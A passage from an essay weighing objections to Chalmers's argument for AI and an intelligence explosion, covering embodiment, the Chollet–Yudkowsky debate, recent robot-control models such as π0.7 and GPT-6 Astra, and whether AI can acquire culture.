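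Heylighen's argument about values is harder to dismiss than Chalmers suggests. A system that improves itself has to tell better versions from worse ones. Heylighen thinks people get the values for this judgment from evolution and culture, and Chalmers expects a rich environment to supply them to an AI. But a thermostat in a busy kitchen has a rich environment and develops no values. A newborn baby already has preferences, such as milk over hunger, and its surroundings shape them. An emulated brain would inherit such preferences, but the designers of a robot built from scratch would have to give it some, and putting it in a rich environment would not settle which ones.

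Designers can do this for narrow goals. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of the board game Go and the goal of winning, and played against itself. Within three days it was far better than any human, without having studied any human games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes the result in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017).

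AlphaGo Zero also counts against Heylighen's view that closed systems stagnate, but only to a limited extent. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program could generate unlimited reliable evidence without outside data. A chemist needs outside evidence to find out whether a compound is poisonous. Emulated scientists in a sealed, simulated town could keep proving theorems and writing software for as long as the computer ran, but they would discover nothing new about malaria, because their world would contain only the biology its makers had put in.

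This is a good objection to a sealed simulation, but Chalmers's argument doesn't require one. If the emulated scientists can ask someone outside to run an experiment, their system is no longer closed. Chalmers did discuss confining early AI systems for safety, but in 2012 he thought it probably inevitable that someone would build an unconfined one anyway.

Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to come from a network of people and computers, which might also count as AI under Chalmers's definition. In 2010 Chalmers stipulated that a human mind extended by technology counts as artificial, and that a sufficiently intelligent one counts as AI of more than human level. The two still disagree about whether people would remain part of the system. Chalmers thinks enhanced humans would be at best a first stage, because he expects the slowness and fixed architecture of biological brains to hold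 such systems back.

### Is the body a cause or a part?

The philosopher Alva Noë holds that perceiving is exploring the world with bodily skills, and that a creature would therefore need a body like ours to perceive as we do. Ned Block replies that Noë has confused what causes an experience with what the experience consists of. Sunlight causes sunburn, but the burn is in the skin. Block thinks experience is likewise in the brain, however much the body helps cause it.

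Chalmers doesn't have to decide between Block and Noë, since the emulation of an embedded system includes both brain and body. But their dispute affects how much a modeller would have to emulate. If Block is right, the modeller can replace the body with anything that sends the brain suitable signals, just as a single number for the temperature could replace the clock's room. If Noë is right, the modeller has to emulate the body's workings too, because leaving them out would be like leaving out part of the brain.

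A robot meets the loop claim more directly than software does, because it acts on a real world with a real body. Software meets the claim only if the critic accepts that acting on a simulated cup is a way of acting on something, in which case the emulation has the right kind of loop. A critic who rejects this probably holds one of the views that follow.

### The brain in a vat

Philosophers have long imagined a brain kept alive in a vat while a computer sends it the signals it would have received from its body. They usually assume that such a brain would have a normal mental life. Thompson and Cosmelli (*Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, 2011) asked what engineers would have to do to keep such a brain working.

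To keep a brain alive in a vat, engineers would need a blood-like fluid to float it in and a pump. The blood supply has to follow the brain's activity from place to place and moment to moment, because active neurons need more. Much of that activity starts within the brain, so nobody outside can schedule the supply in advance, and the brain has to regulate its own life support. The engineers would also have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's commands to move its eyes, without upsetting the brain's chemistry. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best and probably the only way to do this is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs that it controls itself, which would turn the vat into a substitute body.

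Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, responded with "Well - sure", since every version of the story already has some machine standing in for the body. They conclude that the substitute has to be organized like a human body but doesn't have to be made of the same materials. This mostly suits Chalmers's purposes, since an engineer might hope to build much the same kind of body.

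They do insist on artificial senses that are "real (synthetic, not virtual)", which would rule out the software option. Their reason, taken from Daniel Dennett, is that no computer could work out the right signals quickly enough, or store them all beforehand. This is a serious problem for a brain made of cells, which can't wait for the signals, but an emulated brain can be slowed down. If its simulated surroundings take an hour to compute one second of experience, its operators can run the brain at the same pace, and it need not notice. The emulation doesn't need blood either, and has to model the blood supply only where it affects the neurons.

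Nobody knows how far that is. Thompson and Cosmelli ask whether a vat would have to preserve only the neurons, or also the glial cells, which seem to matter for memory, and the immune cells and hormones that affect mood and pain. Anyone planning an emulation has to answer the same question.

Their own thesis is about consciousness. Block had argued that a bodiless brain that came about by chance in exactly the right state would have the experience that goes with that state. They reply that the brain wouldn't be experiencing anything, just as a stomach making its usual movements outside a body wouldn't be digesting anything.

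The comparison assumes the point in dispute. Digestion is something done to food, so it can't happen without food. They and Block disagree about whether experience is a similar dealing with the world or something the brain produces. The comparison works even less well for intelligence, or at least for reasoning, because a chess program running on a simulated computer can still find a real checkmate.

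### Only a living body will do

Other writers apply the idea to intelligence itself. Melanie Challenger, whom Downes quotes, holds that organisms act intelligently because they have whole bodies that "must preserve their own conditions for existence". A bacterium swims towards sugar because it will die without it. Downes objects that her article switches between what causes our thoughts and what makes us who we are, and that neither question is directly about cognition.

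In 2024 the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues gave the most ambitious version of the argument, in a paper on what they call relevance realization. Like Dreyfus, they start from the problem of noticing what matters. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, but the world doesn't supply those, so organisms must first turn a confusing situation into a definite problem. Jaeger's team thinks organisms can do this because they constantly make and maintain themselves, which gives them something at stake. The team argues that no algorithm can fully capture this process, and concludes that cognition is not fundamentally computation.

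If they are right, the second premise fails for any emulation that runs on an ordinary computer. Chalmers could answer as he answered Penrose, and say that engineers could try to build artificial living matter. But the later steps of his case rely on software being easy to copy and speed up, and an artificial organism might be as slow to grow and as hard to copy as a natural one.

It is doubtful that a machine must have something at stake to learn what is relevant. Having their lives at stake explains well why animals pay attention to food and danger, but it doesn't follow that every learner needs such a stake. A medical student learns which symptoms matter even though she doesn't have the disease, and a program that learns from millions of human decisions may pick up much of what people find relevant without caring about any of it. Whether it picks up enough is an empirical question, and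 AI's record since Dreyfus gives little reason to be confident that it won't.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a more cautious view. In a 2025 article on biological naturalism, he argued that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living creatures, so current kinds of AI are unlikely to be conscious. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he thinks machines may have without any experience. His view is therefore compatible with Chalmers's argument for AI.

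Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. He also shows that his argument works without the word "intelligence". It requires only an ability that helps a system make other systems with more of that ability, and he suggests programming. Suppose a machine programs better than any person and writes a successor that programs better still. A critic who says that neither machine is truly intelligent, because neither is alive, has not denied anything the argument requires. To do that, she has to name something the machines will fail to do. Jaeger's team does so, at least in outline, but Thompson and Cosmelli don't try to.

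Critics who care about understanding or experience may reasonably think that this changes the subject. Defenders of the living-body claim reject his further view that copying a brain's structure copies the mind, and the "build it in" reply gives them no reason to reconsider.

### Is the society the intelligent thing?

"The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), the essay Yudkowsky was answering, is the best-known statement of the society claim. In it, François Chollet, who created the widely used machine-learning library Keras, argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He wrote that most human intelligence is stored outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, and that a clever person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He also argued that civilization has been improving its own problem-solving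 at a roughly steady pace for thousands of years, and he expected better artificial brains to join in that process without transforming it.

Part of Chollet's case was that general intelligence does not exist. An octopus's abilities are suited to an octopus's life, and a human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive a week. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when its performance is averaged over all possible problems.

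Yudkowsky replied that we don't face all possible problems. He used a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

of coming up heads. Before any tosses this is one half, after four heads in a row it is five sixths, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about two thirds. Someone who always says 73% will do slightly better with a coin that happens to be biased that way, and worse with most others. The rule is more general because it learns whatever bias the coin has. A person is more general again, since she would also notice if heads and tails simply alternated. None of them would beat guessing in a world of pure noise, but ours has patterns.

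This reply seems right, and it answers the argument from the theorem. As for the octopus, Yudkowsky pointed out that people could probably learn to operate an octopus-shaped robot from a control panel, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes.

Chollet supports the upbringing claim by pointing to children who grow up without human company. The reply is that children have always had people around them, so evolution could rely on that, just as it relied on light for the development of sight. A child's need for company therefore doesn't tell us how much information the company supplies, or whether an engineer could provide that information in some other way. This is a fair reply to that claim. It is weaker against cumulative culture, which we know supplies an enormous amount of information, including subjects such as chemistry that no child is born knowing anything about.

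Yudkowsky offered two games as evidence that one mind can outdo a society. In three days, AlphaGo Zero surpassed what people had learned about Go over many centuries. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that human brains don't combine very well. But Kasparov had learned his chess from the same culture as his opponents, and both games are closed worlds, where success depends almost entirely on thinking.

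A lot depends on whether AI research is more like Go or more like medicine. Yudkowsky doesn't claim it is purely a matter of thought. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, and could use computers but couldn't run new physical experiments, progress might be only fifty times as fast. The figure is invented, but even a much smaller one would mean progress far faster than Chollet's steady pace.

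Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about history. Chollet said that scientific progress is linear, with physics advancing as much in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent progress was linear, but blamed bureaucracy and pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, took a position in between. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives a person great influence, but thought that science does accelerate, because scientists use each advance to make the next. He added that a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

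This bears on Chalmers's reply because, if the intelligent thing is a society, one can in principle emulate a society. Chollet says that civilization will create superhuman AI, so he accepts the first step of Chalmers's case and objects to the intelligence explosion that follows. In 2012 Chalmers responded to a similar idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who held that cultural growth would itself raise intelligence without limit. Chalmers replied that this would take too long. Average IQ scores had been rising by three points per decade, or 90 points in 300 years, and he saw little reason to expect much more from economic and cultural growth in that time. To show how much speed alone might add, he imagined a being that did as much in a second as the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years.

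Chollet does not seem to have withdrawn the essay. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he has more recently argued that making models larger no longer brings general intelligence closer, and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems on their own. At least his emphasis has changed, since in 2017 he denied that general intelligence exists and he now tries to build it. According to an automatically generated interview summary on the website Summify, his own laboratory is aiming for recursive self-improvement without human involvement. That is thin evidence, and the aim would be consistent with the essay if he still expects such self-improvement to yield steady gains.

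Parts of the loop now exist. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes AI systems that automate parts of AI research, and reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude could soon do nearly all of it. As of August 2026, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and looked after the computers. Chollet's defenders can say that society is still doing the work, while his opponents can say that its share is shrinking. If AI systems take over the rest and progress stays about as fast as before, Chollet will have been right about his essay's most important point.

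The table sets out how far Chalmers's reply answers each claim.

| Claim | What it attacks | Does the reply answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | Third premise of the original argument | Yes. A copied adult has had an upbringing, and other AI can have one |
| Upkeep | Third premise of the original argument | Yes, at the cost of building or simulating enough surroundings |
| Loop | Third premise of the original argument | Yes for a robot. For software, only if acting in a simulated world counts |
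| Living body | Third premise of the new version, and for Jaeger's team the second | Not for consciousness. Probably for behaviour, unless life turns out to do something machines can't |
| Society | The idea that one part of the system is the AI, and the later explosion | Yes for the arrival of AI. Still open for the explosion |

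## Can AI be given a body, and does a body make it more intelligent?

Chalmers wrote that AI researchers can simply build in a body, and computers have controlled mechanical arms since about 1961. Attaching a body is easier than getting a computer to use one well, which has taken much longer. Whether using a body well makes a computer better at anything else is a separate question.

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI researchers should have started with sensing and movement rather than abstract reasoning. Their programs reasoned about a stored description of the world, while his insect-like robots had layers of simple rules that linked sensors to movements. One of them, the six-legged Genghis, could scramble over rough ground without a map. In 1992 his group at MIT started on Cog, a humanoid that was meant to learn through its body and from people, somewhat as a child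 does. The insect-like robots worked as intended, but Cog never came close to a child's intelligence.

### From a camera image to a movement

Many of the most capable robots now run on vision-language-action models. The developer starts with a model that has already learned from images and text, and trains it further on recordings of robots until it can produce movements as well as words. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7* (2026), describe such a model in detail. Their company, Physical Intelligence, tests it on robots with one or two arms, some of them on wheels. If someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, it works roughly like this:

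1. A language model picks the next small step and puts it into words, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the cameras should show once that step has gone well. The picture supplies details that the words leave out, such as how to grip the handle.
3. The main model takes in the words, the picture, the angles of the robot's joints, and images from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds.
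4. A smaller network attached to the main model produces the next 50 movement commands. Most of the robots use 50 a second, so this is one second of movement.
5. A simple controller drives the motors to follow the first 15 or 25 commands. Meanwhile the model computes a new batch from fresh images.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat two or three times a second. The picture from step 2 changes only when there is a new instruction or after four seconds. The process is a sensorimotor loop, though a slow one, because for a third to half a second the arm follows commands based on camera images taken before it moved.

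The network in step 4 starts with random commands and adjusts them over five rounds until they form a plausible movement. This method, called flow matching, helps when there are several good ways to do a task. If some people in the recordings reached round a cup on the left and others on the right, a network that learned the average of their movements would knock the cup over.

Training consists of making the recorded movements as probable as possible:

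maximize E[log π(*a* | *o*, *C*)]

Here *a* is the next batch of commands in a recording, *o* is what the robot had recently sensed, *C* is the prompt, π is the probability the model gives to those commands, and E is the average over all recordings. If the recordings include clumsy or failed attempts, the model will learn to copy those too. Physical Intelligence therefore adds labels to the prompt giving each attempt's speed, quality and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies top quality and no mistakes. In tests on laundry, espresso and box building, a version trained without these labels did worse on every task.

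### Learning in simulation

A robot can also learn by trial and error in a simulation. Engineers typically run thousands of copies of a simulated robot and reward the ones that, for example, stay upright while walking at the requested speed. No simulation matches reality exactly, so the engineers give each copy slightly different friction, weight, motor strength and delays. A neural network that learns to cope with all these variations can often control the real robot too, sometimes without any further training.

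Developers often combine the two methods. In *CLIFT* (2026), a Google model on a Unitree G1 humanoid sets a walking speed, an angle to turn to, and targets for the arms and hands, in batches that each cover 1.6 seconds. A separate controller, trained by trial and error, turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot on its feet.

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says that simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces that nobody can measure accurately enough, he explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. In one partial success, in 2019, OpenAI used only simulation to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's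 cube, but the hand completed the hardest scrambles only about one time in five.

Google DeepMind also uses simulation to compare models. For *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), it ran over 90% of its development test episodes in a simulator. Models ranked in much the same order in the simulator as on real robots, but the developers still needed real robots to find out how good a model was.

These difficulties arise from moving a skill out of the simulation. An emulated person who stayed in a simulated kitchen could get used to slightly wrong friction, because it would always be wrong in the same way. So, at least for picking up glasses, Chalmers's software option needs a less accurate simulation than training a robot does.

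### Robots in unfamiliar places

Robots have often worked only in the laboratory where they learned. For *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested robots in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and loose items in a drawer, and the company reports consistent success on various tasks in each home.

The company tested its later model, π0.7, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were unfamiliar to the model, using instructions with three to six steps. It reports a high overall success rate, well above those of its earlier models. It also had the model fold a T-shirt with a pair of long, heavy industrial arms, although it had no recordings of those arms handling laundry. The model did about as well as expert human operators did when they first tried the task by remote control with the same arms.

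Some of the new tasks required more help than this suggests. A person first coached the robot through putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. Physical Intelligence then used this coaching to train the part of the system that supplies instructions, and the robot could do the job alone. People often learn to use someone else's kitchen in a similar way, but the robot did not work out how to use the air fryer by itself. In its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence claims only the "first signs" of an ability to combine old skills to solve new problems.

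Meta's model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned mostly by watching. It trained on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms in use. From this it learned to predict how a scene will change if the arm makes a given movement. To plan, it compares the predicted results of different movements with a picture of the goal and picks the movement whose predicted result is closest. Meta used it to pick up and place objects in two laboratories without training it on data from either. These are simple tasks, but the model needed very little robot video to do them.

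Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) described a general model that could control a robot by writing code, without training on robot movements. The next version divided the work between two models, one to plan and one to move the robot. On long jobs such as sorting rubbish by the local rules, the pair often scored near 80% for progress, while the movement model alone scored 44% at best. Progress scores give credit for partly finished jobs, so the share of jobs completed may be lower.

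The developers also found that 44.5% of subtasks failed with an ordinary Gemini model as the planner, compared with 22% with a planner trained for physical reasoning. Most of the improvement came from fewer bad plans. Even so, if 22% of steps fail, a nine-step job will succeed without corrections only about one time in nine, so the robots need to notice their own failures and try again. They sometimes do. One humanoid dropped a water bottle from its right hand and picked it up with its left, which was nearer.

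In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model that controls a whole humanoid, including its legs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the model can make a robot walk, crouch, tie knots and seal a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand. A smaller version can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Parada gives no success rates and says the robots still need to become faster and more precise.

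### A general-purpose model with a robot

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, released in September 2026. The researchers behind *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) connected it to eight robots, including a humanoid, without training it for any of the robots or tasks. They gave it written notes on matters such as joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes on where to grasp an object. The results depended heavily on the task:

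| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one robot) | 2 of 4 |
| Finding its way and searching (one robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

This shows that a model no longer always needs practice with a new body to control it. But OpenAI's training data may have included recordings of robots, so this does not show that a model can learn to control a body from text alone.

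Astra also had to put a flower into a vase, but the camera on the wrist holding the flower had no view of the vase's mouth. The attempt failed on a robot with one arm, but on a robot with two, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, and then inserted the flower. Astra is unlikely to have copied this from people who operate robots remotely, because they usually watch the scene with their own eyes and so rarely do it. The enactivists emphasized moving in order to see better, and here a model trained mainly for other things did it.

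Astra is extremely slow, however. It spent about 90% of each humanoid run computing what to do, and a single attempt at handling an object took over an hour. In a simulation this hardly matters, because the world stops while the model computes. When the researchers let Astra study recorded demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps, it succeeded 81.9% of the time on RoboDojo, a difficult set of simulated tasks. But a real robot has to keep up with real time, unlike an emulated brain in a simulated world, and it can't keep retrying indefinitely. In one run the joints of a hand reached 62 °C, and in others a robot's torso overheated.

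Astra is rather like Dreyfus's learner driver, since it reasons its way through almost every movement. A vision-language-action model is closer to his experienced driver, because it goes straight from camera images to movement. The researchers tried combining the two on RoboDojo under the usual step limit. Alone, π0.5, an older vision-language-action model trained on these tasks, succeeded 7% of the time and Astra 16%. When π0.5 proposed movements and Astra checked them four at a time, they succeeded 26% of the time. A similar arrangement in which Astra was also given demonstrations reached 54%, but used about seven times as much computing. Dreyfus was probably right that fast, practised responses are important to skill. But π0.5 has them without a human body or upbringing, and it does much better when a slower system checks its movements.

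### Does dexterity need touch?

In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks doubts that current methods will give humanoid robots skilled hands. The robots' makers hope to sell a machine that can do any manual job as well as a person and for less money. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect this within decades.

He argues that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers had already found the right form for the data. Speech systems, for example, usually begin by splitting sound into bands of frequencies. That technique came from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a signal a listener needs. Nobody has developed a standard way to record, store and play back touch, so companies train their robots on video, which leaves touch out.

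To show how much people depend on touch, he describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 of the relevant pressure sensors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

The films show that touch makes people faster and surer. But the woman eventually lit the match using her eyes and whatever feeling she had left in the rest of her hand. A robot might do the same, though the woman had a lifetime of experience with touch. Brooks's historical argument is also weaker for images than for speech. The early successes used networks modelled loosely on the visual parts of animal brains, but many later image models dropped much of that structure and did as well or better with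 enough data.

Brooks mentions a "robot Olympics" of fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. About three months later, in "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics", Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of very difficult tasks after extra training on them. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that chess is easier for computers than the physical skills of a toddler.) Its later π0.7 model could turn a shirt inside out and make a peanut butter sandwich without that extra training. The company's robots do this with two-fingered grippers, and the model receives camera images and joint positions but no touch data. These results are better than Brooks's essay would lead one to expect. However, the company chose the tasks and reported the results itself, and making a sandwich tolerates much larger errors than inserting a plug.

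Astra failed every time it tried to insert a plug. This supports Brooks, since the task depends on feeling when the pins meet the holes. But poor vision or slow reactions might also have contributed to the failures, and the trials don't separate these causes from the lack of touch.

In another experiment, *PanTact* (2026), researchers recorded demonstrations with a wearable device that registers where a person's body presses on things. A humanoid robot given this contact information then had to pick up a small object and hug a bulky one. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with one controller and 16 with another, while a system that tracked only the hands kept failing to support the bulky object. This supports Brooks less than it seems to, because the hands-only system failed for lack of information about where to put its arms. A system that tracked the arms but recorded no contact might have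 done nearly as well.

### How much practice do robots need?

Goldberg thinks the main problem is a lack of data. By his figures, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. A robot needs video matched to the exact movements of its motors, and the largest such collection reported when he wrote contained about one year of video. If people keep collecting data at that rate, he says, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT will arrive in 100,000 years.

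He uses the figure to make a point, not as a forecast. He accepts that general-purpose robots will come, and asks when. He proposes getting robots into paid work soon, using conventional engineering where learning isn't reliable enough, and recording everything they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages.

At Ambi's rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take about 18,000 years. The time depends almost entirely on the number of robots, though, and 10,000 of them working round the clock would need only ten years. Variety is a harder problem, because robots that only sort packages would learn very little about kitchens.

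Robots may also need far less than 100,000 years of their own data. Models such as π0.7 start from networks already trained to recognize a fridge and interpret the word "open", so they mostly have to learn how to move. This may explain why V-JEPA 2 worked with only 62 hours of robot video. Goldberg also doubted that ordinary video of people would help much, because precise movements are hard to recover from it. Physical Intelligence has since reported that its models start to benefit from such video as they grow, and it trained π0.7 partly on first-person video.

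These replies answer Goldberg better than they answer Brooks. Borrowed knowledge and bigger fleets will reduce a shortage of data, but a thousand times more video may not help if video leaves out something essential about touch. So far the robots have been good at tasks where touch matters least, as one would expect on Brooks's view, but there have turned out to be more of those tasks than he suggested.

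AI can therefore have a body, in the sense that a single model can now sense and act through many kinds of machine. For most purposes, though, these machines are much worse than a human body.

### What models can do without a body

Astra's results with robots are modest compared with its results in mathematics. In July 2025, the research organization Epoch AI launched the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of that tier. By September 2026, Astra had solved 97.6% of a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

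A critic would least expect a body to matter in mathematics, and Chalmers's imagined thinker without senses did arithmetic, so ARC-AGI-3 is a better test. It is a collection of small video games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports a score of 62.7% with its standard software for comparing models, and 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. The best AI score was below 1% when the Foundation released the test in March 2026.

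A program that plays such a game has a minimal sensorimotor loop, since its moves change what it sees next. These scores are therefore evidence against the claim that solving unfamiliar problems requires a physical body, but they leave open whether it requires some way to act and observe the result. Like Chalmers's thinker that can read and write, Astra also learned from people with bodies, and it may have learned from their writing much of what it would have learned by having a body.

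### Which human concepts can a model learn from words?

If bodily experience shapes language, a model trained on text should recover some of what people know through their bodies. Xu and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025). "Grounding" here means connecting a word to experience of the thing it refers to.

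The researchers used existing surveys in which people had rated thousands of English words. Some ratings were of qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others were of how strongly people experience what the word refers to by sight, touch, hearing, taste or smell, or how much they use their hands, feet or other body parts when dealing with it. The researchers put the same questions to several language models for about 4,400 words and compared the answers. The models' answers were closest to people's on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, further off on the senses, and furthest off on movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision.

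We would expect this order if language carries emotional associations well and bodily ones badly. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, think such models can help distinguish what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses. This is hard to do by studying people, because almost everyone learns from both. But models trained with images can also differ in other ways from models trained on text alone, so comparing them doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the images.

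Later work makes the limit look less firm. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that Wu and colleagues found models became substantially better at such ratings after training on a sample of human ones. The models may have already picked up most of the information and needed only to learn how to express it, or the human ratings may have given them something new. In either case, they improved without a body, but only by using reports from people who have one.

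These ratings may also reveal little about intelligence. A person who has never walked might rate "stroll" differently from most people and still be an excellent lawyer. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* reasonably argues that if models with and without grounding show no measurable differences, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the question at hand. Xu and colleagues did find differences, but these concerned how people experience things, not how well they reason. *Language writ large* assumes that language models lack grounding and suggests that regularities in language itself, which appear at a large enough scale, may explain why they do so well without it.

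### Does a body help with anything else?

The obvious way to test whether a body makes AI more intelligent would be to train two models that differ only in their data. One would learn partly from robot data, and the other would get the same amount of some other data instead. If the first did better at law, history or algebra, that would be evidence that a body improves intelligence in general. Such experiments seem to be rare, and the robot papers described here don't include one.

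The closest evidence in these papers is about whether robot training harms a model's general abilities. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* compares its planning model with others on tests of image understanding, science and programming, and finds it about as good as similar models. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) reports that its model keeps its general abilities after learning from robots and human demonstrations. Neither paper claims that these abilities improved.

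Training of this kind clearly helps with physical reasoning, which is what the developers were trying to improve. PhysBrain 1.5 is a small model, but it does about as well as Astra across 28 tests of understanding physical scenes. The planner that Google DeepMind trained for physical reasoning led to far fewer bad plans than the ordinary one.

Two experiments with simulated worlds come closer to a proper test. In *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023), Xiang and colleagues had language models learn from a simulated household in which a program did chores and moved objects. The models improved considerably at tasks such as planning chores and keeping track of objects, but most of these tasks concerned the physical world. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie and colleagues trained a model that handles images and text on simple games such as Snake, and it became better at mathematics problems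 with pictures. This result is more interesting because the games contained no mathematics. But steering a snake around a grid is very different from having a body, and the model was also practising reasoning towards a reward, which could help with mathematics even if the model never controlled anything.

Training on text and images has made robots much better, and robots do better on long tasks when their models write out their reasoning before they move. So far, though, training on robot data has not been shown to improve reasoning about other things much. This could change as robot data grows, since a year of it would be unlikely to have much effect on a model trained on 100,000 years of other data.

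*From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) argues that a purely digital notion of intelligence is incomplete, and treats acting in the physical world as a central test of intelligence. By that definition, a body makes AI more intelligent, because AI can't act in the physical world without one. Chalmers's definition is less clear, because it doesn't specify how to weigh a brilliant proof against eleven failures with a plug.

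## Can AI be given a culture?

Chalmers suggested surrounding a robot with other intelligent systems, but didn't say whether these would be people or machines. AI systems have since acquired culture in other ways. Developers train models on what people have written, millions of people then work with the models, and researchers have begun to put thousands of AI agents together to see what they learn from one another. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions and observing the results, and most recent ones are language models with access to tools.

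Groups of agents can look more impressive than they are. A thousand agents usually discover more than one, but they also use a thousand times as much computation. Human culture is powerful because it accumulates, so a student can start from results that nobody could have reached alone. A fair test for AI is whether knowledge builds up over generations of agents beyond what a single agent would reach with the same total computation.

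Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, stated a test of this kind as an inequality, which in simplified notation is:

*R*(*T*, last of *G* generations) > *R*(*G* × *T*, one agent alone)

Here *R* is the score on new problems and *T* is the amount of experience each generation gets. After ten generations, the last agent has had a tenth as much experience of its own as the lone agent. If it still scores higher, it has probably gained something from its predecessors. The inequality is in terms of experience, which only roughly tracks computation.

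### Learning from the human record

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argued that people should think of large models as a new technology of the same kind as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents. These technologies let people use what others have found out. A market price compresses the circumstances of countless buyers and sellers into one number, which loses most of the detail but is still useful. A language model compresses an enormous amount of text and can also rearrange it, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery prose. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers whose ratings shaped the model's answers.

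Farrell and colleagues contrast this with how people and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, build and revise models of it, and form new goals. Cultural technologies depend on these abilities, because without discoveries there would be nothing worth copying. The four allow that an artificial system could have such abilities one day, but in March 2025 they thought all artificial systems were very far from it and that making large models larger would not help. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi return to the argument and call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

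If they are right, a model is part of our culture, as a library is, but does not have a culture the way a child does. That would be a poor answer to the objection that AI lacks a society, since nobody thinks a library is intelligent because of its books.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) presents this view alongside the 2023 argument by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues that machines also produce new culture. The usual example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would make the move, and it had learned to play such moves from games against itself. Professional players have since studied and adopted moves from Go programs, so in this case machines added to human culture.

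AlphaGo is not the kind of large model that Farrell and colleagues had in mind. But developers now train language models in a similar way, by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming, so not everything these models can do comes from imitating text. The claim that AI is very far from exploring a world and revising its beliefs is also out of date. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence that it can do both, but it doesn't set itself new goals in these games, because the designers built the goals in.

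The comparison with libraries is a good account of where most of a model's knowledge comes from. It is less useful for judging what a model can do with that knowledge, since a well-read person also got most of hers from others. Training on the human record gives AI many of the benefits of cumulative culture, but people accumulated that culture, and the test is whether AI systems can do so too.

### What text leaves out

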